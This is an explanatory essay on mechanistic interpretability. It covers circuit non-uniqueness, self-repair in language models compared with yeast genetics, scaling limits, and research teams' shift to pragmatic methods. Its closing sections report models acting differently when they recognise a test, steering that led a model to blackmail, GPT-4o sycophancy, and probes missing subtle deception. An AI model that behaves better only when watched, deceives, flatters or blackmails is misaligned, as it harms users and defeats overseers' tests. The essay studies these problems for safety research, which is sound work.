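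Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is on, but not both", or as "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first". These algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. To test an algorithm, the researchers matched its steps to groups of neurons, then replaced those neurons' activations with values from another input. If the match is right, the output should change as it would in the algorithm. They tested two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total, to different groups of neurons.

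As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the trained networks had exactly one reading. The number fell as networks were trained on more logical functions at once, up to about four, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so a candidate circuit has to get only four answers right. Testing candidate circuits in a language model on thousands of varied prompts would rule out many more of them, but there are also far more to rule out. Méloux and colleagues checked one larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They did not test language models.

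Systems biologists had the same identifiability problem because their measurements were incomplete. Méloux and colleagues knew every weight and activation, but the criteria for a good explanation were so loose that many explanations met them.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Loose criteria can even produce an explanation for a network that has learned nothing. In their "dead salmon" paper, Méloux and colleagues gave BERT, an older language model from Google, random weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and trained a simple classifier to tell positive sentences from negative ones using the network's activations. The classifier did better than chance, although the network had learned nothing about language.

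A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so a classifier can learn that the numbers for "awful" go with bad reviews. The activations contain this information, but the network doesn't use it. Méloux and colleagues cite other work in which circuit searches and interventions also yield explanations of random networks, so a causal test doesn't always rule out such explanations.

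Méloux and colleagues propose using random networks as a standard null model, so that researchers accept a finding only if it is clearly stronger in the trained network than in copies with random weights. Biologists make a similar comparison with randomized networks when they test motifs. In a test on classifiers of this kind, the comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Méloux and colleagues call it a very low bar, since an explanation can beat a random network and still be one of many that fit the trained one. They also want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and report its uncertainty.

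### Stricter tests and the case for doing without uniqueness

Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation of the XOR network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues see more promise in stricter causal tests that require an explanation to account for every state of the network and justify leaving any part out. Wang and colleagues' completeness test is a step in this direction, and their circuit failed the hardest version of it.

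A unique explanation may also be unnecessary. If two explanations predict what a model will do and how it will respond to interventions, a researcher who wants only prediction and control can use either. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This argument is weaker if the explanations agree only on tested inputs, because a safety researcher needs to know what a model will do in new situations, where their predictions could differ.

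Hu and colleagues propose five principles for inferring mechanisms. They also warn that every result depends on how researchers measure it, as the different kinds of ablation show. The indirect-object circuit illustrates what each principle requires:

| Principle | In the indirect-object circuit |
|---|---|
| Treat the choice of parts as a hypothesis | Check whether whole attention heads are the right units |
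| Separate information a network contains from information it uses | Change the information about the repeated name and see if the answer changes |
| Separate the fact that a part matters from what it does | Test whether the last heads copy any name they attend to |
| Work out how the parts' roles depend on one another | Trace which heads steer the copying heads |
| Look for what stays the same in other conditions, then reconsider the choice of parts | Look for the same steps in other models |

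Wang and colleagues did much of what the middle three rows require. For the last row, they looked only briefly at GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model. A small set of heads again affected the answer directly, but not all of them attended to the two names.

The last principle might reduce the number of competing explanations. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly consistent during training and across model sizes while the heads that carry it out change. In such cases, researchers could agree on the steps a model takes even if they disagree about which parts perform them. But more than one algorithm passed the tests for the XOR network, so a more general description will not always leave a single explanation.

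## When removing a part misleads

Researchers in both fields often judge how much a part matters by removing it. If nothing changes, the part may be unimportant, or something else may have made up for the loss. This can happen in three ways:

- **Identical spares.** Several copies of a part do the same job. The example in *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* is a boat with two engines.
- **Degeneracy.** Parts with different structures can do the same job, as sails and oars can both move a boat. *Networked buffering* points out that such parts match one another only in some conditions. On a windless day, for instance, the oars work but the sails don't.
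- **Active compensation.** The damage triggers a change that makes up for the loss, as when a crew with a broken engine turns a tarpaulin into a sail.

Identical spares and degenerate parts are both forms of redundancy that exist before anything breaks, so a complete account of the intact system would include them. That account might omit a change that occurs only in response to damage.

### A behaviour that needs A or B

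Suppose a behaviour works as long as a system has part A or part B. It scores 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The table compares it with a behaviour that needs both parts:

| Parts removed | Needs A or B | Needs A and B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

When either of two parts is enough to produce a behaviour, removing only one changes nothing. Single ablations therefore give both parts a score of zero, even though the behaviour depends entirely on them. When the behaviour needs both parts, removing either one eliminates it, so each part gets full credit and the two scores add up to twice the value of the behaviour.

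One remedy is to average each part's effect over every order in which a researcher could remove the parts. In the A-or-B case, removing A first reduces the behaviour by 0, and then removing B reduces it by 1. Removing B first swaps these values. Each part averages (0 + 1)/2 = ½, and the two halves add up to the whole behaviour. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mentions Neuron Shapley, a method that applies the same idea to neurons.

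But the average is also one half each when the behaviour needs both parts. That is a sensible way to divide the credit, but a researcher can't tell from it whether A and B can substitute for each other or are both needed. Finding out requires the result for every row of the table. With n parts, the table has 2ⁿ rows, including n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples.

| System | Parts | Pairs | Triples |
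|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | 10,296 | 487,344 |
| Genes in baker's yeast | about 6,000 | 18 million | 36 billion |
| Neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token | about 286,000 | 41 billion | 4 × 10¹⁵ |

Testing every pair may not be enough. If a third part C could also do the job, removing any two of the three would change nothing.

### Deleting yeast genes singly and in pairs

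Giaever, Chu and colleagues (2002) deleted 5,916 yeast genes, one per strain, in *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome*. Only 1,105 of them (18.7%) were essential for growth on a rich medium, so yeast can survive there after losing any one of the other 81%.

Duplicate genes explain little of this. Only 8.5% of the non-essential genes had a similar gene elsewhere in the yeast genome, compared with 1% of the essential ones. The true figure for non-essential genes may be slightly higher, because the researchers left out about 100 genes that were too similar to others to delete separately.

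Some genes also looked unimportant only because the yeast didn't need them on a rich medium. For example, Giaever and colleagues found 128 deletion strains that were unusually sensitive to alkaline conditions. Survival is a crude test of a gene's importance, since about 15% of the surviving strains grew slowly even on the rich medium.

Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues made about 23 million double mutants to look for genes that cover for one another (*A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, 2016). They compared each double mutant's growth with the growth expected from the two single mutations. If one mutation reduces growth to 0.9 of normal and another to 0.8, the double mutant should grow at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Growth of 0.5 would be a negative interaction, and growth of 0.8 a positive one. In the A-or-B case, expected growth is 1 × 1 = 1 and actual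 growth is 0, the most extreme negative interaction possible.

They found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. The average gene had negative interactions with about 100 others, or 2% of those tested. Pairs that fully fit the A-or-B example are much rarer. University of Minnesota's *First-ever study of triple gene combinations could help predict risk of disease* reports that about 10,000 pairs, or one in 1,800, are lethal only in combination.

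Negative interactions tended to connect genes with related functions, and genes with similar sets of interactions often belonged to the same protein complex or pathway. Costanzo and colleagues suggest that biologists could therefore predict many negative interactions from what they already know about the genes. But interactions can be missing from the map when several genes can replace one another. Genes for one large family of transport proteins showed fewer interactions than usual, probably because deleting two members still leaves others that can perform the same function.

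Nobody can test all 36 billion triples, so *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions* (Kuzmin, VanderSluis et al., 2018) tested a sample. The Boone Lab's page on the study lists 195,666 triple mutants and 3,196 negative interactions among all three genes. According to *Highly Combinatorial Genetic Interaction Analysis Reveals a Multi-Drug Transporter Influence Network*, three-gene interactions probably outnumber two-gene interactions by about 100 to one. Since there are 2,000 times as many triples as pairs, a triple would then be about 20 times less likely to interact than a pair, and most tests of triples would find nothing.

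### When a cell responds to damaged RNA

Cells can also compensate actively. In zebrafish and mouse cells, El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, studied mutations that make related genes more active. The obvious explanation is that the cell detects the missing protein. Their experiments pointed instead to the mutated gene's own messenger RNA, which the cell recognises as faulty and destroys:

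- Supplying normal RNA for the mutated gene did not stop the response, so the missing protein was not the trigger.
- Disabling Upf1, a protein that cells need to destroy faulty RNA, stopped the response.
- Injecting RNA that breaks down quickly into healthy zebrafish embryos started it.
- Deleting the whole gene, or the stretch of DNA that starts its transcription, usually prevented it, because the cell then had no faulty RNA to destroy.

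In three types of mutant mouse cell, at least half of the genes with sequences similar to the mutated gene's became more active, compared with at most 21% of other genes.

Two ways of removing the same protein can therefore give different results. Zebrafish with a small mutation in the gene *egfl7* look normal, but those missing the entire gene have serious blood vessel defects. A biologist who made only the small mutation could easily conclude that the gene does little. Perturb-seq probably avoids most of this problem, because it blocks transcription and so produces little faulty RNA.

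The response does not always occur. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* reports it in human cells that develop into biological neurons, but not after those cells had matured further. *Chondroitin/dermatan sulfate glycosyltransferase genes are essential for craniofacial development* found no sign of it in zebrafish with mutations in any of three genes.

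### Backup heads in language models

Wang and colleagues (2022) found backup heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed that ablating one attention layer of a language model could cause another to compensate. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, a method that trains networks to work with parts missing. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this "self-repair" for each attention head in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of text. The model partly made up for the loss of many heads in its later layers.

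Gong and colleagues show how badly removing a part can mislead a researcher. On their prompts, GPT-2 small favoured the right name over the wrong one by 2.57. Removing the three main heads that copy the right name reduced this margin only to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

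Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part if researchers measure each part only in the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and look for candidates whose effect grows. This found the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for single ablations. It took 284 runs per prompt (two for each of the 141 other heads, plus two reference runs), whereas testing every pair would take 10,296.

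The result depended on which heads were missing, not just on how much damage their removal caused. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result in an image model, where compensation depended on what the missing block computed.

However, the method works only if a researcher already knows the main heads. It also did less well outside this circuit. Its rankings agreed with the measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

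### Does a network react to damage?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that what looks like "backup" or "self-repair" is mostly the network following its usual rules rather than responding to an emergency. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the right answer's score, and a later neuron always subtracts a third of whatever the first one adds. Together they add 2. Removing the first neuron takes away its 3, but it also takes away the later neuron's subtraction of 1, so the score falls by only 2. The network seems to have repaired a third of the damage, although the later neuron is following the same rule as before.

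To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They adjusted the signal in these neurons in steps, from its normal strength through neutral to fully reversed. Of the 81 later parts they examined, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas a backup that switches on only after damage should contribute nothing at first and then suddenly start to help. Of the 68, 52 worked against the signal, like the later neuron in the example, and 16 reinforced it.

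The study covers only one task, and the researchers picked parts associated with words for truth or falsehood, so the balance between opposing and reinforcing parts may not be typical. Still, its findings fit the results from GPT-2 small, where the backups were already contributing 0.57 before anyone removed the main heads.

It also suggests that researchers could sometimes predict compensation without removing anything. The better a later part's weights were aligned with the main neuron's output, the more strongly that part tended to respond, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This is consistent with Gong and colleagues' proof, which covers measurements of each part's activation and effects but not the weights that connect it to other parts.

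### Less repair in larger models

The newest measurements come from Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, who studied the same name-finding task in six Pythia models. They ablated heads that retrieve the right name until the direct loss was 0.5, then checked how much of it reached the output:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
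| Loss at the output | −0.05 (a slight gain) | 0.38 |
| Share of the loss made up | 110% | 24% |
| Opposition to the right name before ablation | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Much of the difference came from heads that lower the right name's score in the intact model. When the retrieval heads are missing, these heads have less to counteract and so lower the score less, as in Ahmad and colleagues' account. This suppression was much stronger in the smaller model when intact, so more of it could disappear.

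The larger model still had working backups. In a separate test with a direct loss of 0.85, the loss at the output was 0.58. When Gupta and colleagues held the backup heads at their normal outputs so that they couldn't respond, the output loss rose to 0.88. The backup response was also spread across more heads in the larger model. Covering 90% of the helpful response took 34 heads in the 12-billion-parameter model, compared with one in the one-billion-parameter model.

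For this task, single ablations therefore gave a more accurate picture of the larger model, although listing all its backups would take more work. This evidence comes from older models and one narrow task, so the trend may not hold for current models or broader behaviours.

### What carries over from cells

A trained network's weights stay fixed during an ablation test, so any backup for the removed part is already in the network, and a researcher can study it before removing anything. Cells, however, have time to change after a part is removed and before biologists measure them. Fast-growing organisms such as yeast can also acquire new mutations that help them cope.

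A language model could be an exception if developers let it edit its own weights, which ordinary ablation tests do not allow. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters that repaired a damaged copy of itself this way. It limited extreme values in 20 weight matrices but did not recover the original weights. Models of three other sizes failed at the same task.

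Tests on a neural network also take little effort, and a researcher can hold a backup component at its normal output to separate the damage caused by removing a part from the backup's response. Biologists can sometimes block a response too, as El-Brolosy and colleagues did by disabling Upf1, but this also stops the cell from destroying other faulty RNA.

Even fast experiments can't test every large combination of parts. At ten tests a second, a computer could test every pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small in 17 minutes and every triple in under 14 hours. But the indirect-object circuit has 11 main and backup heads, and the model has about 9 × 10¹⁵ possible sets of 11 heads. Testing them all would take about 30 million years, even in a model this small.

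Researchers therefore need a way to choose which combinations to test. They can remove known parts first, as Gong and colleagues did, or use the weights to find likely backups. Based on the yeast map, they might also start with parts that have related functions. These searches work well for finding parts missing from an explanation, but they can still overlook a backup that nobody suspected.

Trained networks therefore share the obstacle of redundancy with cells, but not most forms of active compensation. A large effect from removing a part is good evidence that the behaviour depends on it, but seeing no effect is only weak evidence that it doesn't. The same caution applies when effects are not additive, as in Kendiukhov's single-cell models, or when a fact is stored across many neurons. This caution matters most when developers try to remove a harmful ability, because they have to show that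 no other part of the model can produce it.

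## When circuit-level explanation scales

Researchers can't test every large combination of parts even in GPT-2 small, and the largest current models have thousands of times as many parameters. Circuit-level explanation can work for these larger models only if researchers rarely need to search exhaustively. Whether they do depends on what is being scaled, because larger models, longer lists of behaviours, rarer inputs and longer tasks each cause a different problem.

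### Four kinds of growth

**Larger models.** In the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed for one token rose about twentyfold while the number of parameters rose a hundredfold. Cammarata reports that neurons stay about as easy to understand in models with up to trillions of parameters, so a larger model may have more neurons to study without each being harder to understand. But the work can still be slow. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study in which researchers spent months finding the group of neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

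If 1,000 behaviours each have their own circuit, researchers have 1,000 circuits to explain and 499,500 pairs of circuits that might affect each other. Shared parts would reduce the number of circuits to explain but make interactions more likely.

An explanation can be right about ordinary text and wrong about rarer inputs. When researchers slightly changed the format of the task in the Chinchilla study, the neurons they had found accounted for less of the model's performance. Ordinary testing also finds rare failures slowly. An explanation that fails on 0.3% of inputs still has a 5% chance of passing 1,000 random tests, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million tests.

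Longer chains of computation are harder to explain with circuits. Most circuits explain how a model chooses one token, but a model working as an agent may write thousands of tokens, use other software and read the results. If an explanation predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will predict all the steps in a 100-step chain correctly only about 37% of the time. Models also usually pick each token at random from the likely ones, and methods that trace small changes through a network can't trace them through a random choice.

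But long chains can have a simple structure. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the essay in which Google DeepMind's team explained its change of direction, describes a project by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin. They compared a model trained to reason at length with the model it was made from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. They then had the original model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

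### Five billion pairs or a million edges

A model with 100,000 parts has about 5 billion pairs of parts (100,000 × 99,999 / 2). If only ten inputs to each part matter, it has a million edges that matter. At one second per test, a computer would need 158 years to test all the pairs but less than 12 days to test those edges. Doubling the number of parts would quadruple the time needed to test the pairs but only double the time needed to test the edges.

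The smaller figure applies only if researchers can find the ten inputs without testing all the others. The weights of a trained network help, since they give the strength of every connection. Researchers must also be able to ignore the remaining inputs. Suppose a part has ten strong inputs that each add 1, and 90,000 weak ones that each change the total by 0.0001. If all the weak inputs push in the same direction, they add 9, almost as much as the strong ones. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel and typically change the total by about 0.03. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by counting strong edges, so they have to remove the weak inputs together and measure the effect.

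### Five conditions for scaling

The evidence from both fields suggests five conditions under which circuit-level explanation could scale. Any of them could turn out to be false.

Circuit-level explanation scales only if the parts have short descriptions. The best evidence that they do comes from Tigges and colleagues, who gave a language model descriptions of individual neurons and had it write text to activate them. The neurons responded more strongly to this text than to anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to achieve with a vague description. But this test doesn't show what else activates a neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2021 study in which the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT followed a convincing pattern. In a different dataset, the sentences that most activated the same neuron didn't fit that pattern.

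Circuit-level explanation also scales only if strong interactions are few. Tigges and colleagues' other main result suggests they are, since their model lost little performance when they removed its weak activations. The best objection is that weak effects can add up, as in the omnigenic model of disease. In language models, this may happen only on prompts too rare to affect average performance.

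Circuit-level explanation scales only if models reuse the same structures across behaviours. Otherwise, every new behaviour will need a new explanation. Refusal is a good example of reuse. Google DeepMind's team cites its finding that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations, so removing that direction makes the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. However, the small network discussed earlier used two separate adders when one adder would have been enough, and Sheng and Fu's logic models needed extra components to combine rules.

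For circuit-level explanation to scale, researchers must be able to measure redundancy. Gong and colleagues measured it in GPT-2 small, but only by starting from attention heads they already knew. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often behave much the same overall after losing entire layers. They take this as evidence that individual parts reveal less than how the parts are organised.

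Finally, tests must be able to refute a wrong explanation. The prediction that a sparse model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones could easily have failed. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define mechanistic interpretability partly by its use of falsifiable explanations. They want an explanation to match the model's output, and each of its steps to match the model's activations at the corresponding layer. The XOR network is the best objection to this standard, because tens of thousands of interpretations matched its activations.

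The evidence is strongest for short descriptions and few strong interactions, at least on ordinary text. It is much weaker for reuse and redundancy, which researchers have mostly studied in small models or single behaviours.

### Can anyone summarize a terabyte?

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that even good methods would be limited by how much a person can take in. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built something far simpler instead. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

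This is a strong argument against a short explanation that could replace the model. There are far fewer possible paragraphs than possible terabyte files, so almost no terabyte file has an exact one-paragraph summary. But a useful explanation doesn't have to reproduce everything in the model. A reader can use a paragraph about how a library arranges its shelves to find any book, even though the paragraph contains none of the books' text. Similarly, "these heads copy the name they attend to" describes what the heads do with thousands of names without listing them.

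Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat compression as part of understanding. A physicist can replace a long record of a pendulum's positions with an equation and its starting conditions, then use them to predict where it will be next. Compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Purely random data can't be compressed or explained. They argue that a network that performs well on new data must have picked up regularities from its training data, and that these give researchers something to explain.

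People might still be unable to understand those regularities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that allow neural networks to generalize. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true. Nobody has shown that it holds for large language models. The circuits understood so far are evidence for it, but researchers have mostly published the circuits they managed to understand.

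Even if the principle is true, it may not cover everything that matters for safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models sometimes memorize answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". Google DeepMind's team similarly thinks a model has some legible structure that drives its main behaviour, plus a long tail of messier rules that also affect performance. Researchers have made little progress on the tail. Hendrycks and Hiscott's best point is that a short explanation will leave out these edge cases, where they expect many of the risks. An accurate summary of a model's usual behaviour can therefore omit an input that makes it do something dangerous.

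### Answering one question at a time

One reply is that nobody needs to summarize the whole model at once. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to people who seem to want to cause harm. They wrote 129 two-choice questions, and the model answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting a harmful purpose, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

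The researchers traced the fall to attention. Normally, certain heads attend to the correct option and pass on its letter. When the prompt included a harmful purpose, harm features affected the keys and refusal features affected the queries. Together they lowered the match score for the correct option, so the heads attended to it less. Suppressing a single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93% on the 129 questions. The researchers also tested other explanations, including that the model had come to represent the wrong answer as true.

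This explanation fits in a paragraph, even though a full description of the model would not. But it covers only one behaviour in one format, and the researchers knew what to ask because the wrong answers were easy to see. Answering one question at a time works well for investigating a known problem. It helps less with a harmful behaviour that nobody has noticed, because a researcher has to suspect the behaviour before looking for its circuit.

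### Explanations written and checked by AI agents

AI agents could also keep track of explanations that are too long for a person. A thousand agents, each checking one connection a minute, would get through a million connections in about 17 hours, but 5 billion pairs would take them nine and a half years. Cammarata wants researchers to study networks directly, with agents running experiments to test each explanation.

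The best evidence so far comes from Tigges and colleagues, whose agents wrote neuron descriptions that another model could use to predict and simulate the neurons' activity. Google DeepMind's team also reports that some kinds of investigation are now systematic enough for agents to carry out. Describing neurons one at a time is easier than explaining how thousands work together, and agents have not yet produced a tested account of a whole large model.

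Errors would matter more in a longer explanation. If agents label a million edges with 99% accuracy, 10,000 labels will be wrong, and nobody will know which ones. An agent can also give a correct answer for the wrong reason, as when GPT-5 described the indirect-object circuit from published papers. Researchers could guard against both problems by having agents commit to an explanation before a separate program tests it on new inputs and interventions.

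Success would mean predicting the effects of interventions, but not necessarily producing an explanation a person can follow. People might be able to read any part of the account but not all of it, much as no biologist has personally checked every entry in a large gene database. They would have to rely on the tests and on agents that don't mislead them.

### Why two leading teams changed course

In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the ambitious aim as a highly accurate "MRI" that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He wanted researchers to achieve it before models became overwhelmingly powerful. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that a real MRI scan can show which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron, so the comparison suits a less detailed kind of interpretability.

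Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had given up hope of complete reverse-engineering by July 2025, when he spoke to the podcast host Robert Wiblin. The summary of the interview suggests the more modest target of detecting, 90% of the time, 90% of the concepts a model is using, and filling the gaps with other methods. In December his team announced that it would work on specific safety problems and judge methods by their performance on measurable tasks.

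A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to focus on a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of detail.

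Some of the teams' stated reasons are about whether full reverse-engineering is feasible, and others are about how urgently they need results:

| Stated reason | Team | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Features in superposition, especially across layers | Google DeepMind | Feasibility |
| Errors in sparse autoencoders that show no sign of going away | Google DeepMind | Feasibility |
| Self-repair, which makes ablations hard to interpret | Google DeepMind | Feasibility |
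| Long tasks that involve sampling and the use of tools | Google DeepMind | Feasibility |
| The cost of models designed to be interpretable | Google DeepMind | Feasibility |
| A real chance of human-level general AI within two to five years | Google DeepMind | Urgency |
| Models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down | Anthropic | Urgency |
| Incidents that need investigation, including attacks on real computer systems | Anthropic | Urgency |

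Researchers' turn to more urgent work is poor evidence that full reverse-engineering is impossible. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This gives researchers more reason to look inside models, whether or not they can explain every circuit.

Google DeepMind's reasons are more relevant to the sceptic's argument. Two of them, superposition and the errors in sparse autoencoders, would matter less if the 2026 neuron studies are right and researchers can use neurons directly. Self-repair and long tasks would still be obstacles. The team doesn't rule out the ambitious approach succeeding with more time and investment. It thinks its strongest argument is that practical work seems to have more impact, and it would want short feedback loops even if human-level AI were 20 years away.

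### The case for keeping the ambitious aim

Cammarata argues that researchers became pessimistic because they misread the evidence. If networks were never as tangled as they seemed, disappointing results from sparse autoencoders don't show that reverse-engineering is too hard. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

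Potts argues that AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists, who carry on even though their systems are harder to study. But as of August 2025, he had no example of interpretability succeeding in making AI safer. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, OpenAI noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, OpenAI did not use circuit analysis for either step.

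Others object to judging research by its short-term usefulness. One commenter on Google DeepMind's essay pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before working them out. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The essay largely accepts that some researchers should pursue open-ended questions, but argues that too many already do.

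*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers keep only the methods that beat simpler ones on a chosen task, they will select for good scores and may discard methods that improve understanding. The essay also warns that tools which translate a model's activations into ordinary language can describe thoughts the model never had. Google DeepMind's team does allow for tasks that test understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. Researchers could use such tasks to measure the field's progress without giving up on explanation.

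### A theory that ignores most of the details

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes a different way to deal with scale. It predicts a "learning mechanics" that would describe a network's training process and broad statistics, such as how its error falls as it grows, without trying to explain every circuit. This theory would relate to mechanistic interpretability as physics relates to biology. The paper notes that a map at full resolution would be as big as the world and of little use.

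Size can make this kind of description easier. If a network's parts vary independently by about 100% of their average value, the average of 100 parts will typically vary by 10%, and the average of a million by 0.1%. For the same reason, physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following any particular molecule. Some of the theory's best results come from assuming that networks are infinitely wide, which simplifies the mathematics.

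The authors consider complexity the main obstacle, and it is also the main obstacle to understanding circuits. But we could have a good theory of averages and still know nothing about a particular behaviour. For example, a rare harmful response might have almost no effect on a model's average error. The theory could still help interpretability researchers understand why certain features form and which ones to expect in other models.

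### Prediction and control without a full mechanism

Doctors often work without knowing the full mechanism of a drug or disease. They used aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain and inflammation. They also use biomarkers, measurable signs such as the level of a protein in the blood, to detect a disease or follow its progress. Hendrycks and Hiscott similarly recommend that AI researchers start from patterns of activity across many neurons and skip the individual circuits.

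A probe works like a biomarker. It is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect something, such as a harmful request, from a model's activations. Steering is more like a drug, because it changes the model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one. Researchers can find the direction by comparing the model's activations on two prompts. If a layer's activations are (3, 1) when the prompt describes a test and (1, 1) when it describes a real user, the difference is (2, 0). Subtracting this from later activations should make the model act less as if it is being tested.

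Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, stresses that the direction came from a single pair of prompts and that more elaborate methods did no better. He still finds sparse autoencoders useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but not for detecting or changing a known concept.

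Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. It is based on a table, called a Jacobian, of how strongly small changes in one set of numbers affect another. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text, and a few noisy positions can spoil the average. For example, sensitivities of 2, 2 and −7 at three positions average to −1, which has the wrong sign. In October 2026, researchers working with Anthropic introduced an improved version, the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, calculates a separate table for each group, mostly discards the groups that give poor results, and filters out spurious words. The new lens was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but it doesn't show which circuit produced them.

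Biomarkers and drugs also show how these methods can fail. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs for irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors. Irregular heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs suppressed them, but two of the drugs increased the number of deaths. Probes carry a similar risk. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives people more subtly.

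Lindsey's team met a version of this problem with Sonnet 4.5. Several steering directions completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, but did not lead it to blackmail, as another direction did. Removing the visible sign of test awareness was not enough to change the model's behaviour. The direction that led to blackmail also needed checking, because it might have contained something that caused bad behaviour by itself. Google DeepMind's team doubts that this happened, but thinks it is important to test. Researchers would need some account of what drives the behaviour, though not of the whole model, to predict which direction would work.
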